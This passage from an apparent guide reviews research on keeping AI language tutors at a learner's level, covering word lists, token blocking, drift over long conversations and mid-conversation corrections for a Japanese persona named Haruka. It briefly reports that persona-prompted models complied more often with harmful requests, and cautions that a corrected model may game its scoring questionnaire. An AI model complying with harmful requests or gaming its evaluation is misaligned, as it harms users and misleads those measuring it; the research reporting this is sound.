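With GPT-4o, the list cut the off-list share by more than half at A1 and by about a third at A1+. All ten activities improved at A1, and eight improved at A1+. The list made almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini. At A2 it helped neither model, possibly because the much larger A2 set already covers most of what a tutor would write in simple Chinese.

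The comparison probably overstates the list's benefit somewhat, because the other prompt referred to a list that it didn't include. A prompt that described A1 properly might have done better. The study also looked only at the openings of lessons, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have kept to the list over a conversation.

Off-list characters are easy to miss by eye, so a program should count them. In one published reply, a short email for an A1 student, Lin-Zucker and colleagues identify one off-list character, the 愉 of 愉快 (pleasant), and ask why the model didn't write 快乐 (happy). But seven of the email's 49 characters are missing from the list printed in the A1 prompt, including all four in 告诉 (tell) and 希望 (hope). The 乐 in 快乐 isn't on that list either, though it is on the A1+ list.

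Unlike a word list, a character list allows unfamiliar words made of listed characters. 东 (east) and 西 (west) are both on the A1 list, but together they mean "thing". Lin-Zucker and colleagues welcome such combinations because they want students to meet familiar characters in new words. A list of permitted kanji would make Haruka's messages easier to read aloud but not necessarily easier to understand.

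### The Spanish study

*Linguistic Control in AI Text Generation* (Getino-Diez and García-Madariaga, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how to make a model keep to a list. The texts were meant for absolute beginners in week 11 of a first Spanish course. Each prompt came with two files, one listing the course vocabulary by category and the other giving example sentences for all the grammar taught so far. The model had to use only those words and structures, but it could change a word's gender, number or person and use names freely.

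The researchers compared ChatGPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard prompt with an extended one, and rich file formats (a spreadsheet and a Word document for ChatGPT, PDFs for Claude) with JSON, a lightweight plain-text format for structured data. With three types of text (city descriptions, personal introductions and dialogues), this made 24 combinations. In November and December 2024, they generated 30 texts for each combination, 720 in all, each in a new chat. Newer models have since superseded both models.

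The standard prompt stated the rules once. The extended prompt gave the model a role, repeated that the texts were for beginners, and put key instructions in bold. It also paired each rule with a matching prohibition ("No additional words are allowed"), named tenses to avoid, and restated the main rules at the end.

| Model | Prompt | Off-list words | Off-list structures per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
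| ChatGPT-4o | Standard | 10.32% | 1.43 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Extended | 4.39% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 0.93% | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Extended | 0.46% | 0 |

The choice of model mattered most. Claude with the standard prompt kept to the list far better than ChatGPT with the extended one. The extended prompt still more than halved ChatGPT's share of off-list words, to just under 5%, the usual limit for comprehension. With both prompts, Claude stayed within the stricter limit of 2%, which researchers associate with reading without help.

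The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive value means the first option in the row had fewer violations.

| Comparison | Words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against ChatGPT-4o | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Extended prompt against standard, both models | 0.67 | 0.57 |
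| Extended against standard, ChatGPT-4o only | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| Extended against standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| JSON against spreadsheet and Word file, ChatGPT-4o | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| JSON against PDF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.37 | 0.22 |

File format had no consistent effect on adherence, but JSON roughly halved the wait before a reply began, from 3.90 to 2.05 seconds for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.81) and from 7.80 to 3.97 seconds for Claude (*d* = 0.92). This matters less for Haruka, whose list is short enough to paste into the system prompt as text.

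Dialogues had a smaller share of off-list words (2.44%) than city descriptions (4.38%) or introductions (5.25%). This is encouraging for a conversation partner, but the model wrote both sides of each dialogue, so it never had to answer a student who brought up something unexpected.

The extended prompt changed several things at once, so the study can't show which of them helped. The results are good evidence about how to get a model to follow a list, but because every condition included the files, they don't show how much the list improved the texts.

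### Why a list cannot guarantee compliance

Listing words in the prompt makes the model more likely to use them, but the model still chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. If 海水浴 is the most natural next word, the model may well write it even if it isn't on the list.

A weaker model may not benefit from the list. When Yuan and colleagues put the complete list of permitted English words in Qwen2.5-7B's system prompt, the violation rate was 45.43%, versus 41.69% without the list. This rate appears to be the share of dialogues containing any off-list word, so it isn't comparable with the Spanish percentages.

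It is also unclear which words the list should allow. Yuan and colleagues exempted names and any off-list word that had already come up in the dialogue, since a partner who can't repeat the student's own word would sound odd. They acknowledge that a fixed list can still exclude valid derived forms of words on it. Japanese has the same problem. A student who knows 楽しい (fun) may or may not recognise 楽しみ (something to look forward to), and it isn't clear from the list whether Haruka may use it.

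Sometimes the topic requires a word or form that the prompt doesn't permit. In six of the Spanish introductions, Claude explained that a person spoke a language because they "live" in a country for some number of years. The correct verb was "lived", but the prompt allowed only the present tense, so Claude wrote something that didn't make sense. For a beginner, such a sentence may be worse than one unfamiliar verb form.

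Requiring the model to use listed words can also distort a text. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) had GPT-4o write Arabic essays at different CEFR levels. They compared features such as sentence length and grammar with those of reference essays, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. One prompt named only the level, and another also required words from a short list matched to the topic and level. The list raised the match on reading level from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered the match on the overall profile from 0.74 to 0.65. The researchers suggest that the model built its sentences around the required words. Guidance on sentence structure, without a list, produced a closer match on both measures (0.99 and 0.91). The paper's abstract attributes the last two results to the word lists, but its tables and conclusion do not.

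### Blocking words during generation

A hard limit has to act on the generation itself. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* describes two controls that many model interfaces offer.

A ban list, which excludes chosen tokens, is the simpler of two ways to control which tokens a model produces, according to a 2024 survey. The other is a logit bias, which can make tokens less likely without excluding them. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains that, with a full block, the software removes the forbidden tokens at every step and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

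*SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared blocking with prompting and found that blocking did worse. Both systems used Llama 3.1 70B to write English stories for B1 learners, with each story meant to teach ten new words. One system blocked words the learner didn't know and forced the new ones in. The other generated a story from an ordinary prompt. A program then compared the story with the list of known words and gave the model the words to replace, repeating this five times. The list of known words was never in the prompt.

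Blocking left 6.71% unknown words, while prompting with rewrites left 0.64%. People who had learned English as a second language also gave scores out of 5 to 50 stories from each system. The rewritten stories scored higher for grammar (4.08 against 3.56) and much higher for how well they illustrated the new words (3.88 against 1.24). Scores for coherence, interest and overall quality did not differ significantly.

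The grammar was probably poor because blocking acts on one token at a time. If the best word is unavailable, the model has to take a less likely one and continue from there. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this distortion. Forcing in ten new words probably made the grammar worse, so the comparison doesn't test blocking alone. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, blocking reduced violations from 41.69% to 9.36%, while average quality fell from 4.06 to 4.00 out of 5.

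In Chinese, rewriting with the same method left only 19% of the words that the stories were supposed to teach. The method's results also depended heavily on the model. Averaged over three levels of English, the share of unknown words was 0.52% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.78% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 5.52% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

### Length, selection and upkeep

None of these studies compared lists of different lengths for the same learner, so the choice of length is a matter of judgment. In the first weeks of a course, a complete list with a "use only" instruction makes sense, because the list is short and the label "N5" would set the level far too high. By the end of the first year, the model can probably infer much of the vocabulary from the label, and a sample of 30 to 100 expressions may be enough to illustrate the level.

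How best to choose the words is also untested. Jin and colleagues drew theirs at random, which avoids favouring one topic but can waste space on words like 灰皿 (ashtray), which appears on many N5 lists. Common verbs, adjectives and time words are more useful because they fit almost any conversation. A few whole phrases also help because they show how the words combine.

The Spanish researchers grouped their vocabulary by category and their example sentences by purpose, but they didn't compare this with an ungrouped list. The main benefit of grouping may be that a teacher can see what is missing.

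To keep the list current, Kamzela and colleagues designed their system to take the known words from a flashcard program that records what the student has studied. A teacher could instead add the words from each textbook chapter and remove any that the student marks as unknown. An outdated list does more harm when the model is told to use only the listed words than when the list serves as a sample, because it excludes words the student has since learned.

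The best-supported advice is to test the list on the model that will use it. In these studies, the effect of adding a list ranged from halving the violations to no benefit, depending on the model and level.

### Haruka's prompt with a list

This passage can follow the example dialogue:

> Your friend knows the expressions below. They are a sample of N5, so you may also use other words, but no harder ones.
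>
> - People and places: 私、友達、家族、先生、学校、駅、海、店
> - Time: 今日、昨日、明日、毎日、先週、来週、夏、冬
> - Actions: 行く、来る、見る、食べる、飲む、買う、読む、話す
> - Descriptions: 大きい、小さい、暑い、寒い、おいしい、楽しい、好き、とても
> - Phrases: いいですね、そうですか、どうでしたか、どこに行きましたか
>
> Use a listed word when one fits, in any form the grammar limits allow, but do not try to use as many as possible. Names of people and places are fine. If a topic seems to need a harder word, make a simpler remark about it.

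The passage presents the 36 expressions as a sample and adds a mild preference for using them. "Do not use harder words" restates the limit as a prohibition, as the extended Spanish prompt did. The warning against fitting in too many listed words is a precaution based on the Arabic results. The last sentence gives Haruka a way to stay on a difficult topic, as she does with global warming in the example dialogue.

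## How adherence changes over a long conversation

Haruka's prompt now includes a persona, a description of N5, an example dialogue and a word list. Most of the evidence for these additions comes from single texts or from scores averaged over a few replies. But a student may chat with her for half an hour, and a prompt that keeps her first reply at N5 may have much less effect on her thirtieth. Researchers call this gradual loss of adherence "drift". Some call it "persona drift" when the model moves away from its character, and Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call it "alignment drift" when the model moves away from the target language level.

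### What an average hides

Suppose Haruka's replies in a six-round conversation have TMRs of 8, 10, 13, 15, 18 and 20%. They average 14%, which is also the score of a tutor whose every reply is at 14%. For the student, the two conversations are quite different, because Haruka starts out much easier than the steady tutor and ends up harder. The slope of the best-fitting straight line through the six values shows this. With *r* for the round:

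$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{6}(r-3.5)(\text{TMR}_r-14)}{\sum_{r=1}^{6}(r-3.5)^2} = \frac{43}{17.5} \approx 2.5$$

Haruka's TMR rises by about 2.5 percentage points a round, while the steady tutor's slope is zero.

The average also depends on when the test stops. Haruka would score 10.3% over the first three rounds and 17.7% over the last three, so a short test makes a prompt look better than it is when adherence declines over the conversation.

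TMR can also rise because the conversation gets harder, even if the prompt keeps its full effect. The first reply in most chats answers a greeting, which is easy at any level, and later replies cover more. To separate the two causes, a developer can run the same conversation with a second tutor whose prompt sets no level. If the second tutor's TMR stays at 25%, the gap between the two tutors shrinks from 17 points to 5, and the limit has lost most of its effect. If it rises from 20% to 32%, the gap stays at 12 points, so the limit still works and the harder conversation explains the rise.

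### Four ways to test a long conversation

Researchers have used four designs, and each mixes the effect of length with something else or leaves something out:

| Design | How it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chat | A second model plays the user, and the conversation develops freely | The simulated user may change too, and the models influence each other |
| Fixed history | Researchers write the earlier turns, and the model writes only the next one | The model's own mistakes never build up |
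| Dialogue prefix | Researchers record one long conversation and place longer and longer parts of it before the same test questions | The user's messages don't react to the replies, and the test questions change the subject abruptly |
| Real users | People talk to the model | Topics change, and people get tired or adapt to the model |

The problem with self-chat has appeared in experiments. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a style characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, each shifted towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

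The formatting of the transcript can also affect drift. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied simulated conversations between a client with a persona and an adviser. It measured drift by asking the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, then comparing the answers. The client saw either an ordinary transcript with role labels or one that labelled each line as its own or its partner's. The relabelling reduced drift with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, and it eliminated "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors the other. Some of the drift when models talk to each other may therefore come from losing track of who said what, which is unlikely to happen in the same way with a human user.

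A fixed history avoids these problems because every model receives the same text. It also removes one likely cause of drift, since the earlier turns contain none of the model's own mistakes. *Retcon* placed the instruction stating the CEFR level after the history, directly before the reply. The instruction therefore stayed equally close to the reply in long and short conversations, unlike a level stated once in a system prompt. For this reason, the results are useful for learning how to control the next reply but provide little evidence about whether a system prompt's effect fades.

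With dialogue prefixes, the model wrote the earlier replies itself, and the test questions are equally hard at every point. This design also takes much less work than holding a new long conversation for every question. Tests with real users are the most realistic, but changes in their results are hard to explain. For example, a student who has warmed up may ask harder questions in the sixth round than in the first.

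### The Spanish lessons

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan used self-chat to test Spanish tutors at A1, B1 and C1. They ran 30 conversations at each level with each of four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 360. Each conversation began with the student saying "Hola" and lasted nine rounds, which gave 3,240 tutor replies to analyse.

The researchers scored every reply on six measures: three Spanish readability formulas, length in tokens, mean dependency distance and surprisal. The table gives average scores on the Fernández Huerta formula, on which a higher score means easier text, and average lengths, both calculated from the published estimates:

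| Model | Readability at A1 / B1 / C1 | Tokens per reply at A1 / B1 / C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 / 88.2 / 80.2 | 115 / 192 / 238 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 / 93.0 / 80.5 | 93 / 175 / 256 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 / 86.6 / 79.2 | 163 / 218 / 251 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.5 / 91.8 / 88.2 | 100 / 211 / 266 |

Averaged over whole conversations, the three levels came out in the intended order. From round to round, however, readability fell at all three levels and the differences between them shrank. Replies also grew longer and more similar in length. The main exception was Gemma at B1, whose replies suddenly became easier to read near the end according to two of the readability formulas.

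The statistical tests in the study don't show that this convergence is significant. The researchers used linear mixed-effects models, which take account of the fact that replies from the same chat resemble each other. For each combination of language model and measure, they fitted:

$$\text{score} = \text{average at A1} + \text{effect of level} + \text{effect of chat} + \text{error}$$

This tests whether B1 and C1 replies differ from A1 replies over the conversation as a whole. There is no term for the round, so the evidence for drift is the shape of the curves. A direct test would add the round and its interaction with the level:

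$$\text{score} = \text{level} + \text{round} + (\text{level} \times \text{round}) + \text{chat} + \text{error}$$

The interaction between level and round shows whether the gap between levels shrinks over the conversation. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run this test.

The study describes alignment drift as a return to unconstrained behaviour. The converging curves make this a reasonable reading, but the study didn't include a tutor prompted without a proficiency level, so there is no default curve to compare them with. Even the C1 replies became harder, which suggests some of the change came from the conversation moving beyond greetings.

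The simulated student makes the convergence harder to interpret. Its prompt didn't specify a level, so it could answer an A1 tutor in fluent, complicated Spanish. If each tutor gradually adapted to the same kind of student, the three levels would converge even if the system prompt were still as effective as at the start. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the student may have drifted and influenced the tutor, but they did not analyse its messages. They don't expect human students to make much difference, because other research found that models also struggle to follow system prompts over many turns with real users. But a real A1 student can't start writing C1 Spanish in the fifth round, and their short sentences might help keep the tutor's language simple.

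### What happened with learners of Japanese

Jin and colleagues looked for drift in conversations between Qwen2.5-72B and six students. They plotted the share of unknown words and the share of replies understood over six rounds. With the two prompts, the replies gradually moved away from the students' level. When a separate program steered the choice of each word, the share of unknown words stayed low and didn't meaningfully rise.

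This is the best evidence that level drift affects real learners, but it is limited. Each point on a curve comes from at most six replies, so one student's answer moves the share understood by about 17 percentage points. The study shows the curves but doesn't report figures for each round or test the trend. The steered version had the same students and number of rounds, which is some evidence that the students' questions alone didn't cause the rise. But steering strong enough to hold the level could also have hidden the effect of harder questions.

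The researchers published the first four rounds of one conversation, between an N4 student and the model with the detailed prompt:

| Round | Student | Model | Sentences in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests talking about regions of Japan to visit | Asks which region and recommends Kyoto | 5 |
| 2 | Wants to ski and drink beer in Hokkaido | Describes the snow, says beer is 格別 (exceptional) in the cold and recommends miso ramen | 5 |
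| 3 | Asks for restaurant recommendations | Suggests sushi, ramen and a seafood market | 5 |
| 4 | Has never skied, asks for recommendations and how to get better | Covers affordable sushi, ski school, equipment hire, craft breweries and a beer hall | 9 |

The last reply is far too difficult for a pre-intermediate student, with phrases such as 庶民的な価格 (prices ordinary people can afford). Jin and colleagues observe that the model began to ignore its instructions especially once the student asked for recommendations. They suspect that models learned fixed patterns in training for some kinds of request, such as listing recommended items, and that these patterns speed up the return to near-native language.

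The fourth reply may have been long because of the question rather than because it came fourth. It was also longer because the student asked two questions at once, and because the speech-recognition software seems to have turned スキー (skiing) into 好き (liking), so the model had to check what the student meant. To find out how much position mattered, a researcher would have to ask the same question in the first round.

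Jin and colleagues also compared these conversations with their simulated ones and found the simulated ones formulaic and sterile. One simulated N5 student used the phrase 徐々に増えてきている (gradually increasing), where a real beginner would probably have said something much simpler or got stuck.

### Personas over more than a hundred rounds

Nine rounds in Spanish and six in Japanese are too few to show what happens over an hour of conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations of more than 100 rounds, though it tests personas instead of language levels. The seven models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000 or the office manager Michael Scott. The researchers also ran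 every test without a persona.

The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions like "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented conversations, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread or plans for a trip to Lyon. The researchers generated each conversation twice, with the questions in a different order, so that one badly placed question would not determine the result. They then used prefixes of different lengths from these conversations to test personality, knowledge of the character, instruction following and safety.

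Another language model rated each reply in the long conversations for the character's knowledge, style and consistency, and all three ratings declined. In the goal-oriented conversations, the ratings were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The conversations fit well within each model's context window, so the software had not cut off the system prompt. The automatic ratings were fairly reliable, matching a researcher's rating exactly 64% of the time and falling within one point on the five-point scale 94% of the time.

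As the conversations went on, the characters' replies became more like those the model gave without a persona. In personality tests, the characters became less like themselves and more like the ordinary model. The researchers also searched for combinations of words that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one, and found 41% fewer in the final round than at the start. HAL 9000's replies became more like an ordinary assistant's, without turning into nonsense or the voice of a different character.

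The answers sometimes improved as the persona faded. At first, the models followed general instructions less well with a persona than without one, and they were more likely to comply with harmful requests. Both differences shrank during the interviews. A developer who measured only answer quality might therefore conclude that the system was getting better.

Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some. The characters were all famous and distinctive, which makes drift easy to detect. Haruka is a cheerful student from Osaka, and her character could fade without anyone noticing because an ordinary assistant is already cheerful. The study doesn't show how fast her N5 limit would fade, but the difference between the two kinds of conversation suggests that she would drift less when chatting about her weekend than when planning the student's holiday.

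### Newer models

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), published in October, tested more recent models on whether they maintained a state established earlier in the dialogue. This is the percentage of cases in which they did:

| Turn | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96% | 54% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 32.5% | 95% |

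All three models declined, but the differences between them are much larger than the decline in any one. The longer conversations covered only 40 scenarios, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. Between turns 20 and 50, GPT-5.4 lost four scenarios, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost six and DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost two. The researchers also suggest that a gap between recalling something and complying with it may widen in longer conversations. If the same is true of proficiency limits, Haruka might correctly answer that her student is at N5 and still write an N2 sentence.

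In a smaller test in the same study, GPT-5.4 maintained the state in 93.3% of 30 scenarios in English and 86.7% in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 6.7 and 10 percentage points lower in Japanese. The difference for GPT-5.4 is only two scenarios, but all three models did worse in Japanese, so it would be unwise to test a Japanese tutor only in English.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) appears to show a much steeper decline, but it measures survival rates, which fall even without drift. Six models took part in interactive stories based on 100 films, and a run ended when a reply contradicted something the story had established. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs still going after 20 turns. A constant 4.2% chance of a contradiction on each turn would produce the same result, because 0.958^20 is about 0.42. Drift would mean that this chance rises from turn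 to turn. Likewise, the share of Haruka's conversations without a single difficult word will shrink as they get longer, even if her TMR never changes.

There is also evidence that drift can level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far the word probabilities of models playing users were from those of a reference model at each turn. The gap settled around a stable level instead of continuing to grow, and another model's ratings of the replies stayed steady or improved slightly. This is consistent with the results for fictional characters, because if a model is returning to its ordinary behaviour, drift should stop when it gets there. Levelling off doesn't help a beginner, though, if the tutor settles at near-native Japanese.

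Better models still drifted in these tests, but none of the tests measured language level, and newer models have appeared since. The results therefore don't establish how many rounds a current model would keep to N5.

### Why the replies drift

The earliest of the main explanations is that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed it after finding significant drift within eight rounds of self-chat with Llama 2 70B, a model that is now several generations old. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is:

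$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s_B|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $|s_B|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $i$ receives at step $t$. Suppose Haruka's prompt has 400 tokens and each round adds 100. If the model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be 80% after one round, 29% after ten and 9% after forty. Real models don't weight all tokens equally, but new text still competes with the prompt for attention.

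Li and colleagues also found that boosting the share artificially helped, which suggests that attention is a cause of drift and not just a side effect. A result from *Persistent Personas?* fits this explanation too. One of its tests put exact requirements in the latest message, such as using at least four different conjunctions. In most rounds, models with a persona met these requirements about as well as they had at the start. So the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation, at least recent ones.

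Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster in goal-oriented conversations even when the conversations had the same number of tokens, so fading attention doesn't explain why the type of conversation matters.

Imitation of earlier turns may explain part of this. In an interview with HAL 9000, the history is full of replies in character, and each is an example for the next. A history of recipes and travel plans contains fewer such examples. Similarly, when a language tutor uses a difficult word in one reply, it becomes more likely to use another later. The success of *Retcon* suggests that models do treat earlier replies as examples. But imitation only explains why a mistake persists. If a tutor's replies were too easy as often as they were too hard, imitation would not make the conversation steadily harder.

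A model's trained habits could determine which way its persona drifts. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models sarcastic and cold personas for 100 turns. The sarcastic personas became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, both moving towards the model's default style. Because the two personas started with different styles, a pull towards the default explains both changes better than a general tendency to become more or less emotional. Jin and colleagues' lists of recommendations look like the same process on a smaller scale.

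But the default persona can shift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its internal state resembles that of its usual assistant persona.

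They then ran conversations of up to 15 rounds in which these models had no system prompt and another model played the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. All three tested models did this, regardless of which of three models played the user. Because they had no assigned persona to lose, neither fading attention to a system prompt nor a return to the default can explain the shift.

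The user's latest message explained much more. From its content alone, the researchers could predict 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Some of the apparent effect of a long conversation may therefore come from the kinds of messages people send later in it. However, the axis measures how assistant-like a model is, and a reply can be very assistant-like at any language level.

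This supports a further explanation, that the model accommodates the user. A student's short sentences could lead a tutor model to write short sentences too, while a request for ski advice could lead it to write a guide. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that training rewards models for socially desirable replies, which may make it harder to keep to an unusual role. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a system can seem more familiar and attuned to its user while it is drifting. A student might enjoy Haruka's increasingly fluent replies without noticing that they understand fewer of them.

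These explanations are compatible, and probably all apply to a language tutor. Most plausibly, the level limit loses influence as the conversation grows, the latest request and the model's habits determine what replaces it, and earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. This account is still a hypothesis, because none of the studies of attention, default styles and internal states measured language level.

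### Testing Haruka for drift

A developer can separate some of these causes with a small test based on dialogue prefixes:

1. Write 40 messages that an N5 student could send whatever Haruka has just said. Include several requests for recommendations.
2. Generate conversations with Haruka's full prompt and with a version that has no level description, limits, example or word list. Repeat both with the messages in several different orders.
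3. Stop each conversation after 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, and ask the same ten test questions each time.
4. Plot TMR and tokens per reply against the number of rounds for both versions.

If the full prompt is losing its effect, the gap between the two curves will shrink. Shuffling the messages also shows whether the requests for recommendations are causing the problem. If Haruka answers them with long lists even in the second round, the type of request is the cause, and a rule about recommendations may help more than any fix for long conversations. If she answers them simply at first but with long lists after 30 rounds, the length of the conversation matters too.

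The test questions should cover ordinary subjects, such as food and weather, so that a beginner could understand a good answer. The developer should also read some late replies, because a stable TMR could mean that Haruka has started repeating herself.

The fixed messages leave out the student's reactions, so real students should also try the persona for as long as they would normally practise. Six rounds are too few if a session usually lasts thirty. Marking unknown words after every reply would make a long conversation tedious, but students could mark them in every fifth reply, which would still show whether later replies are harder to understand.

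## Correcting the model during the conversation

If Haruka starts at N5 and then drifts, the developer can correct her during the conversation. The available remedies depend on the developer's access to the model. Reminders require only the ability to message the model, while choosing among drafts requires paying for several replies to each message. Steering the choice of each word requires the model's token probabilities, and fine-tuning requires a model that the developer can train.

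### Reminders and specific corrections

The most thorough test of reminders is *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The persona had either frequent or occasional symptoms, such as losing focus partway through a task. The researchers tested six conditions, with 25 conversations for each combination of model, persona and condition, or 1,200 in total. Each conversation had 28 turns (14 rounds).

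After every four turns, the same four models rated the simulated student's latest messages on 18 items from an ADHD questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. Without correction, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, so by the end the student showed few of the assigned symptoms.

The researchers tried three corrections:

- **Reinjection** repeated the full persona prompt word for word.
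- **A generic reminder** told the model, in two sentences, to remember the persona in its system prompt and reflect it naturally.
- **A behavior-specific instruction** named what had slipped. A separate monitor model compared the current rating of each symptom with the first one, read the last four messages, and wrote two to four sentences about what to show more or less.

The software inserted the correction just before the simulated student's next reply, then removed it from the history. It used reinjection and the generic reminder either on a fixed schedule (after turns 8, 16 and 24) or when a drift detector found that the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. It used the behavior-specific instruction only when the detector found drift.

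| Correction | Timing | Change in score per four turns | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2.39 | – | 7.6 |
| Generic reminder | Fixed | −1.86 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Generic reminder | Detected drift | −1.74 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Reinjection | Fixed | −1.56 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Reinjection | Detected drift | −1.47 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Behavior-specific instruction | Detected drift | −0.32 | 87% | 18.9 |

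The rates of decline cover only the period after turn 8, when corrections could begin. Much of the drift had already happened by then. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with behavior-specific instructions and by 19.9 points without correction, so the decline was about 61% smaller with the instructions.

Waiting for detected drift had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule, probably in part because a detector can act only after the persona has slipped. The detector also typically triggered more corrections, with four reinjections or five reminders compared with three on the schedule. Monitoring seems to have been more useful for choosing the content of corrections than for timing them.

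The corrections also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points between ratings when the software had just repeated the persona, and fell by 5.2 when it hadn't. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep drop at the start of each conversation, so it exaggerates the contrast. In separate runs, repeating the persona five times instead of three reduced the total decline only from 13.1 points to 12.8.

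The 87% figure warrants some caution. The monitor wrote its instructions from the same 18 items that determined the score, so the model may have learned to score well on the questionnaire without becoming a more convincing student. The instructions were also meant to restore the behavior of the first four turns, even if that behavior portrayed the persona poorly. The study didn't test whether the corrected replies sounded natural or what the procedure cost.

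It didn't test language proficiency either. The ADHD persona drifted by showing too little of something, whereas Haruka would drift by using words and grammar she should avoid. Even so, the comparison suggests what to try. Suppose the student says they ate fish by the sea, and Haruka answers with five sentences containing 海水浴 (sea bathing) and 格別 (exceptional). The developer could add one of these notes before her next reply:

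| Correction | Note to Haruka |
|---|---|
| Generic reminder | Remember the persona and the language level in your system prompt. Continue in a way that fits them. |
| Reinjection | Haruka's complete system prompt again |
| Behavior-specific instruction | Your last reply had five sentences and used 海水浴 and 格別, which are too hard for your friend. Write two short sentences this time. If you need those ideas, say 海に行く and とてもおいしい. Do not mention this note. |

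A simple program could write most of the last note by counting sentences, looking up words above N5 and filling in a template. Difficult grammar would need another check, perhaps by a language model. Since the note affects only the next reply, the software can prepare it while the student is reading, which adds almost no delay. As in the ADHD study, the software should remove the note after that reply so that old corrections don't pile up.

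Repeating 海水浴 in the correction might make Haruka more likely to use it again. Nobody has tested this, so the note is worth comparing with one that gives only the easier wording. As with other word-based controls, the final evaluation should use a different word list from the one used for the notes.

### Choosing among several drafts

A note added before the next reply can't stop the student from seeing a difficult reply that was already sent, so the software has to check each reply before sending it. The version that needs the least computation checks one draft and asks for another only if the first fails. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* describes an earlier experiment of this kind by Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues (2025). With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B used the grammar a student was practising in 91% of replies. The share rose to 96.3% when the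 software also checked each reply's grammar and requested a new reply if the grammar was above B1.

Jin and colleagues had the model write five drafts of each reply. A program estimated each draft's TMR from a word list and sent the draft with the lowest rate. If two drafts tied, it sent the shorter one.

This rule can select a useless reply. Suppose the student writes that they went to the sea, and the drafts include these three:

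- 海水浴日和でしたね。 (It was perfect weather for sea bathing, wasn't it?)
- いいですね。海で何をしましたか。 (Nice. What did you do at the sea?)
- そうですか。 (I see.)

If the last two drafts contain no word above N5, both have a TMR of 0%, and the program sends "I see." A better rule would first reject drafts that are too hard, then choose the best reply from the rest. A language model could make that choice.

The six students of Japanese in the trial did not understand 41.7% of rounds when each reply was chosen from five Qwen2.5-72B drafts. That was fewer than with the short prompt (60.6%) but the same as with the detailed prompt, which needs only one draft. The share of unknown words was slightly higher than with the detailed prompt (12.1% against 11.0%). Of the four methods, students rated this one's replies the most natural (7.50 out of 10) but its conversations the most effortful (5.83).

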